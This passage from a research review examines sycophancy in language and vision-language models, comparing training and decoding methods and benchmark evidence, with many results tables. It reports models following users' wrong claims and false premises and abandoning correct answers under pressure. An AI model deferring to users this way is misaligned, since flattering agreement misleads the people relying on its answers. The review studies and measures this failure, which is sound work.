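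The perfect result from copying activations is less impressive than it looks, because someone first has to write a version of the prompt that removes the pressure and keeps the evidence. Anyone who has that version could just use the model's answer to it, so Yang and Yeung present the result as an upper bound. Copying activations also doesn't train the model. A model fine-tuned on examples of both resistance and updating did well on similar puzzles but showed signs of memorizing the templates.

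Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, studied the same trade-off on ordinary questions. After the model answered, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a reference note with evidence for the right one. Ma and colleagues trained four models with DPO to resist the pressure, to update on the note, or to do both. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, on a fact-checking dataset (EX-FEVER) and a set of questions about lesser-known people and things (PopQA):

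| Training | EX-FEVER, yields to pressure | EX-FEVER, updates on note | PopQA, yields to pressure | PopQA, updates on note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Update only | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +11.5 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | −46.9 | +13.5 |

Training only on resistance severely impaired updating on EX-FEVER but did not impair it on PopQA. Training on both behaviors avoided that damage, but across the four models and four datasets it failed to improve both in 7 of 16 cases. Three of those cases involved Qwen3-8B, which seldom yielded even before training.

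In principle, balanced data prevent a model from relying on the user's opinion. If a green and a yellow banana each appear once with a user who says "green" and once with a user who says "yellow", the user's remark doesn't predict the answer, so the model can lower the loss only by using the picture. Sun and colleagues' method, SCOPE, balances its contexts for a similar reason. In practice, Ma and colleagues found that models don't always learn both behaviors from mixed data, and they suggest this is because many of the same neurons and attention heads contribute to both.

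### Opinions as weak evidence

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found the same link when comparing current models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The suggestion was correct in half of these questions. A low sycophancy score can therefore reflect a general tendency not to change answers. System prompts that warned against sycophancy also tended to reduce both rates.

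Models were also about as likely to follow the user when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. This suggests that they were overweighting the opinion as evidence more than they were trying to please the user. If so, an opinion contrast of zero is the wrong target when the user knows the subject. Training on randomized opinions teaches a model that users are right no more often than chance, which is false for most questions people ask about their own work.

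*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that a model can pass tests of resistance and updating without tracking how reliable a source is. The paper therefore adds a third test, in which the model should reject a claim that has the same form as one it should accept but comes from a source described as unreliable.

### False premises about a picture

Among the results from image-contrast training, mDPO's score on MMHalBench's false-premise questions comes closest to measuring sycophancy. One such question would be asking the color of a dog when there is no dog in the picture. The Bunny model scored 0.83 out of six on these questions before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. These questions account for about half of mDPO's overall lead over DPO on the benchmark.

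This category contains only 12 questions. If scores vary by about 2.5 points between questions, the standard error of the difference between DPO and mDPO is about one point, so the gap of 2.67 is probably not due to chance. The model's average on the other seven categories also rose, from 2.39 with DPO to 2.79 with mDPO, so it does not seem to object to every question. But Wang and colleagues report only one training run for each method.

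To reject a false premise, a model has to check the picture, which an image contrast trains it to do. Resisting a user's opinion is different because the model has to keep an answer it already has. A model that accepts a false premise may be deferring to the user or just ignoring the picture.

One can separate these explanations by first asking a neutral question about the same detail. *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs neutral questions with leading ones. For a picture of six ducks, the neutral question is how many ducks there are, and the leading one is "Why are there five ducks in the image?" If a model answers "six" to the neutral question and then explains why there are five, the false premise has overridden a detail the model had identified correctly. MMHalBench's false-premise score doesn't include this comparison.

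### Contrasting neutral and leading questions

Zhao and colleagues also developed a decoding method that contrasts the two versions of the question and leaves the picture unchanged. A language model rewrites the user's question in neutral terms, and the program computes

logit = (1 + α) · logit for the neutral question − α · logit for the leading question

This is the formula from context-aware decoding, with the user's remark as the part to subtract. The method also adjusts α according to how much the two distributions differ, and applies a plausibility cutoff. A further step is meant to correct for emotional wording, but as written it has no effect, because it multiplies every token's probability by the same factor and then rescales.

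The main test added misleading remarks to POPE's yes/no questions, such as "It seems like there isn't" when the object is present. These are the accuracies on the adversarial questions, along with the share of answers changed by the remark that went from "yes" to "no":

| Model | Neutral question | Leading question | Leading question with the method | Changes from "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
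| Qwen-VL | 82.2 | 49.0 | 85.6 | 98% |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 75% |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 55% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 46% |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 79.9 | 9% |

The last column suggests that part of the drop is not sycophancy. The remarks pointed toward "no" when the object was present and toward "yes" when it was absent, so a model that followed them should have changed its answers in both directions. Almost all of Qwen-VL's changes were to "no", and almost all of mPLUG-Owl2.1's were to "yes". Adding a remark seems to have pushed each model toward one answer, whatever the remark suggested.

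The method restored accuracy to about its level on neutral questions. With α = 0, the method amounts to answering the neutral question, so the rewriting alone could explain most of the recovery. Only Qwen-VL clearly exceeded its neutral score. Even that gain may come from the cutoff, because the baseline samples its answers and Yin and colleagues showed that a cutoff helps with sampling.

All the remarks in this test were also wrong, so moving away from the user's suggestion always helped. But suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 for the neutral question, and a correct remark from the user raises this to 0.95. With α = 1, the formula multiplies 0.55 by 0.55 / 0.95 for the right answer and 0.45 by 0.45 / 0.05 for the wrong one. After rescaling, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.93, so the correct remark leads the model to answer incorrectly.

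### Do evidence contrasts reduce sycophancy?

There is very little direct evidence that training on contrasts in the evidence reduces sycophancy. mDPO's gain on 12 false-premise questions is encouraging, but those questions test a different skill. The consistency methods reduce sycophancy, but they vary the user's stated opinion and keep the evidence the same.

He and colleagues' test of context-aware decoding on CoPE-Bench is more direct, and it points the other way. The table shows how often five models followed the user's wrong claim, and how often they adopted the passage's answer, before and after adding the contrast:

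| Model | Follows the user's wrong claim (%) | Adopts the passage's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.3 → 44.6 | 50.3 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5 → 42.6 | 50.5 → 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.9 → 28.1 | 40.8 → 49.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 13.8 → 22.1 | 58.1 → 59.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.1 → 26.9 | 57.0 → 60.5 |

The contrast made all five models more sycophantic, and for four of them this effect was larger than the improvement in using the passage. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate of following the user rose from 26.4% to 48.4% even on prompts without a passage, where the contrast must have amplified the user's claim as if it were context. The same problem occurred in the banana example, where "brown" scored higher than "green" when the altered input lacked both the picture and the remark.

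This result is about decoding. A training loss with labeled answers would not reward the user's wrong claim in the same way. The result also doesn't cover contrasts that keep the claim in both inputs and change only the passage. In the banana example, such a contrast favors "green".

He and colleagues' own method asks the model to quote the user's claim and the relevant part of the passage, then weakens the model's attention to the claim and strengthens its attention to the passage. Without any training, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user's wrong claim 6.0% of the time, down from 24.5%, and adopted the passage's answer 60.2% of the time, up from 50.5%. Applying the same adjustments to randomly chosen words made both rates worse than with no adjustment, at 30.2% and 42.0%. The benefit therefore depends on correctly identifying which words are opinion and which are evidence.

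## Testing whether trained models rely on the evidence more

A model that scores higher after training may have learned to use the evidence, but it may also have become better at guessing or at answering in the expected format. To distinguish these explanations, researchers remove or change the evidence and check whether and how the answers change.

### Withholding the evidence

A blind baseline repeats the same evaluation or training run with the evidence withheld, to measure how much of its score a model can earn without it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The models often described the missing images in detail, so reading a model's explanation can't replace a blind baseline.

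*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) did the same with medical cases from the NEJM benchmark, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) with ActiveVision, a set of 85 visual puzzles such as counting connected regions. These are some of the accuracies from the three papers, in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
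| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 |
| ActiveVision | GPT-5.5 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Models can rarely guess the answers on ActiveVision without the images, but GPT-5.5 also did badly with them, while people averaged 96.1%. A low score without images therefore shows that the answers are hard to guess, but not whether a model ignores the images or can't make them out.

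The figure of 70% to 80% somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro without the images, but random guessing among four options gives 25%. Subtracting 25 points from its scores with and without images lowers the share it kept to 45%. Asadi and colleagues also state that blind accuracy always exceeded what the images added. By their own counts, this was not true for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA, where the images added about 37 points.

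The result also depends on how the image is withheld. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o was right 70.3% of the time with no image and 63.3% with an empty one. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA without a picture did worse on text questions than Vicuna, the language model inside it. Some of the drop in scores when the image is withheld may therefore come from unfamiliar input rather than the lost evidence.

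Running the blind test before and after training can show what the training changed. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions similar to those in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video. The model's score rose 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them. It had mostly learned patterns in the answers, such as "2" being the answer to more than half the counting questions.

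They then removed the 54% of the benchmark's questions with the most predictable answers. On the remaining questions, fine-tuning raised the score by 17.4 points with the videos and by 11.7 without them. The trained model scored 16.7 points higher with the videos than without them on these questions, compared with 12.4 points higher on the full benchmark. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4.

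The gap between a model's scores with and without pictures can mislead if the model was trained on input contrasts. Suppose a model scores 60% with pictures and 40% without them before training, and 60% and 25% afterward. The gap has grown from 20 to 35 points, but the model is no better at answering questions about pictures. The loss may just have made correct answers less likely when the picture is missing. The blind score is therefore useful only alongside the ordinary score.

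Removing every question that a model can answer without the image also has drawbacks. Asadi and colleagues dropped each question that any of three models had answered correctly this way, which left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the remaining set is harder than an ordinary visual test. Chance could also explain two changes in the models' ranking, which involved differences of 1.1 points on 428 questions and 2.0 points on 514.

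### Replacing the evidence

Some models need an image to answer the yes/no questions about objects in POPE, but not much of the image's detail. In *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026), all seven models tested fell to about chance without images, so POPE looks sound on a blind test. But deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model by only about three points.

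Lan and colleagues then took questions about objects that were in the picture and altered only those objects. They blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out a box around it, or had an image editor replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still said that the object was there, in percent:

| Model | Original | Shape blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
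|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Replacement is the clearest test because a black patch shaped like a baseball glove is still some evidence of a glove. That may be why Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" 90% of the time with the patch and only 35% of the time after a replacement. The last column may still overstate the errors, since "yes" would be correct if the edit failed or the picture contained another glove.

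In a replacement test, the answer has to match the new evidence, because a model could change its answer simply because it noticed an edit. It also helps to know how the model answers without the evidence. Lee and colleagues therefore asked each question five times without a passage and kept only the questions that got the same answer every time. They then supplied a passage that contradicted that answer, and counted a model as following the passage only if all three of its responses did.

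Their results show that a single replacement test may not generalize. On ConflictQA, a dataset of contradicting passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage 2.5 times as often when it appeared as an image instead of text. When the models received two contradicting passages, one as text and one as an image, reversing their order changed which form 8 of the 13 models favored.

### Scoring questions in pairs

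A stricter test pairs two inputs that require different answers to the same question, and gives credit only if both answers are right. *NaturalBench* (2024) groups two photographs with two questions. A group could contain photographs of a green banana and a yellow one, with the questions "Is the banana green?" and "Is the banana yellow?" Question accuracy requires correct answers to one question for both photographs. Image accuracy requires correct answers to both questions about one photograph, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be correct.

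| Strategy | Single answers | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Assume that bananas are yellow | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| Use the picture correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Question accuracy most directly tests whether a model ignores the image, because a model that gives the same answer whatever the image shows scores zero. A model that relies on its prior still gets half credit on image accuracy.

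GPT-3.5 without images stayed at chance on *NaturalBench*, even after fine-tuning on half the questions. On several older benchmarks, the same fine-tuning sometimes let it match LLaVA-1.5 trained with the images. The correct answers in those benchmarks were very unevenly distributed. For example, "yes" was correct 97.5% of the time for a repeated MME question about whether an artwork is a painting.

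*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a similar test with 346 images, 181 of them edited by people. Each of its 455 groups repeats one question with different images, and a model gets a group right only if it answers correctly for every image. GPT-4V got 31.4% of the groups right, and the other models tested at the time got less than 16%. Coin flips would get 25% of the two-image groups right, so many models were probably repeating the same answer.

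About 16% of the questions in HallusionBench come without an image, and an uncertain response to these questions counts as correct. A model that learns to abstain when the image is missing can therefore score higher without getting any better at using images.

For text, researchers call such groups contrast sets. Each pair of original and edited film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues could serve as one if a classifier had to label both reviews correctly. A model can fail a pair in any of these tests because it misread the evidence, so a low score alone doesn't prove that it ignored the evidence.

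### Why a likelihood drop is weak evidence

The input contrast can itself serve as a test, but methods such as mDPO and PEA-DPO train a model to increase it, so a rise means that the training has met its own objective. Feng and colleagues nevertheless cite the growth of the margins in their loss as empirical support for PEA-DPO.

A likelihood can also fall without changing the answer. In Lan and colleagues' tests, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" fell after every alteration to the object, yet often stayed positive. If the log-odds fall from 4 to 1, for example, the model still gives "yes" a probability of 73%.

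The measurement is more informative if its inputs are altered in a different way from those used in training. If a model trained on masked pictures also responds correctly when objects in a picture are replaced, it has learned to do more than detect masks. Even then, a change in the model's answers is better evidence than a change in likelihood.

### Three methods on the same data

Few papers train several methods on identical data. Liu and colleagues did so with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO, using the same 21,400 examples and training settings. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

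| Measure | Untrained | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, % of responses with an error | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Object HalBench, % of mentions that are wrong | 27.9 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| MMHalBench, % of answers with an error | 56.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| AMBER yes/no accuracy, % | 71.8 | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| HallusionBench, % of single answers right | 41.7 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
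| HallusionBench, % of question groups right | 4.0 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

The two contrast methods led clearly on AMBER. DPO led on Object HalBench, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noisy captions. Its lead may come largely from shorter answers, since it is large when errors are counted per response but small when they are counted per object mention. If errors are independent, the two rates imply about 1.5 object mentions per response for DPO and 2.1 for mDPO. If DPO mentioned as many objects as mDPO, about 17% of its responses would contain an error. This estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster.

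The contrast methods' lead on AMBER may also be smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall for one of the two answers. DPO scores 82.6, mDPO 86.3 and SymMPO 87.7, so on F1 the contrast methods lead by about four and five points instead of nine and eleven.

DPO's accuracy and F1 together imply that training raised the share of one answer, either "yes" or "no", by about 54 percentage points. For the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO's scores of 69.2% accuracy and 84.6 F1 can't come from the same set of yes/no answers, because the right and wrong answers would add up to more than 100%. The scoring program may have treated unclear responses differently in the two measures. In either case, DPO's low accuracy could partly reflect how the model answered yes/no questions, not only what it saw.

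The paired score is the best test in this comparison of whether a model ignores its context, and it shows no advantage for the contrast methods. DPO and SymMPO each got 33 of the 455 question groups right, and mDPO got 31. On the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO got 47 right, mDPO 42 and SymMPO 48. All the trained models did better than the untrained ones, but they still failed about nine groups in ten.

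### Six methods on two datasets

The comparison of regenerated and edited pictures by Deng and colleagues covered two newer models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. These are each method's average scores over five benchmarks:

| Training | Interleave, regenerated | Interleave, edited | OneVision, regenerated | OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
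| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO had the highest average every time, beating DPO by 0.7 to 3.0 points. The other contrast methods mostly beat DPO too, but on OneVision with edited pictures they all scored within 0.3 points of DPO.

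BLINK, a test of visual perception, accounts for much of IC-VCO's lead over the next-best method on Interleave (68% with regenerated pictures and 69% with edited ones). Many BLINK questions include more than one image, and IC-VCO is the only method here that trains on prompts with two images, so its advantage on BLINK may simply come from more training on that format.

The anchor term complicates the comparison with DPO, which has no anchor. Without its anchors, IC-VCO led DPO by only 0.75 points on Interleave with edited pictures. Testing a version of DPO with an anchor would show how much the contrast itself adds. In mDPO's original experiments on Bunny, adding only the contrast to DPO helped more than adding only the anchor.

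Anchors may also explain why training on edited pictures left IC-VCO below the untrained Interleave model on AMBER's questions about relations. mDPO and SymMPO stayed at about the untrained model's 74.5%, while DPO reached 76.2% and S-VCO 79.2%. In all four settings, the three methods with anchors did worse on relations than the three without them. Removing IC-VCO's anchors raised its relation accuracy from 70.5% to 73.6%, so the anchors may have lowered accuracy more than the image contrast did. The shortage of edited relations can't fully explain the gap between methods with and without anchors, because the same gap appeared with regenerated pictures.

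The paired scores on HallusionBench, as a percentage of question groups, offer some support for the contrast methods:

| Model and pictures | Untrained | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO | IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleave, regenerated | 25.90 | 27.93 | 31.43 | 31.23 | 31.55 |
| Interleave, edited | 25.90 | 30.11 | 30.99 | 31.65 | 33.07 |
| OneVision, regenerated | 24.95 | 31.67 | 36.94 | 36.50 | 36.26 |
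| OneVision, edited | 24.95 | 37.88 | 37.45 | 37.67 | 35.98 |

With regenerated pictures, the three contrast methods beat DPO by 3.3 to 5.3 points. With edited pictures, the advantage was smaller on Interleave and disappeared on OneVision. A model may therefore learn much of what the contrast loss is meant to teach from carefully made training pairs. This fits the PEA-DPO results, where good response pairs produced most of the improvement without the image loss.

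### Other reasons that scores mislead

MMHalBench has only 96 questions, so SymMPO's rate of 42.7% and mDPO's 50.0% differ by seven answers, a gap that can easily arise by chance. Results would also vary across repeated training runs, and most of these papers don't measure that variation.

When a language model grades the outputs, scores can vary between runs and between papers. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts varied even at its most predictable setting, so they averaged three rounds of grading. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4 for HallusionBench to save money, which makes their scores hard to compare with those in other papers. On MMHalBench, the same LLaVA-1.5-7B without further training scored 2.11 in Feng and colleagues' table, 2.19 in mDPO's and 2.26 in Liu and colleagues'. That 0.15-point spread is three quarters of the 0.20-point improvement mDPO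 originally reported for the model.

Differences in evaluation and training data make error rates hard to compare across papers. POVID's error rate on Object HalBench is 48.1% in Feng and colleagues' table and 35.9% in Liu and colleagues', although both results are for models that started from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Feng and colleagues also compare PEA-DPO's 4.3% with the 35.7% from mDPO's original paper, but mDPO reached 19.9% when trained on Liu and colleagues' data. The gap between PEA-DPO and mDPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

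Feng and colleagues tested whether PEA-DPO preserved general ability and report that accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, rose from 49.1% to 51.9%. But *MMGist* (2026) found that five recent models averaged 66.7% on AI2D from the text alone, so a gain of this size can't show that the model reads diagrams better. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* offers a more suitable kind of test, on which six open models scored between 34 and 61 points lower without the image.

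The critique of contrastive decoding showed that a general push toward "yes" can be mistaken for better vision. To check for this, Guan and colleagues compare how often a model says "yes" with how often "yes" is correct. They also calculate the share of its errors in which it said "yes". If that share is far from one half, the model leans toward one answer.

### Which models the results cover

Most of the training experiments use open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The most common, LLaVA-1.5, dates from 2023. VPPO's 32-billion-parameter model is an exception, and it gained less than half as much over ordinary training as the 7-billion-parameter version did.

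The benefit may be smaller for models that already use pictures well. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, IC-VCO's lead over DPO was smaller on OneVision, which had the higher score before training. CED also improved Qwen3-VL-8B the least, and that model started with the best scores on most perception tests. In Lan and colleagues' replacement test, LLaVA-1.5-7B still reported the missing object 63% of the time, compared with 27% to 35% for the newer Qwen3-VL models. Results on LLaVA-1.5 therefore probably overstate how much there is to correct in a current model.
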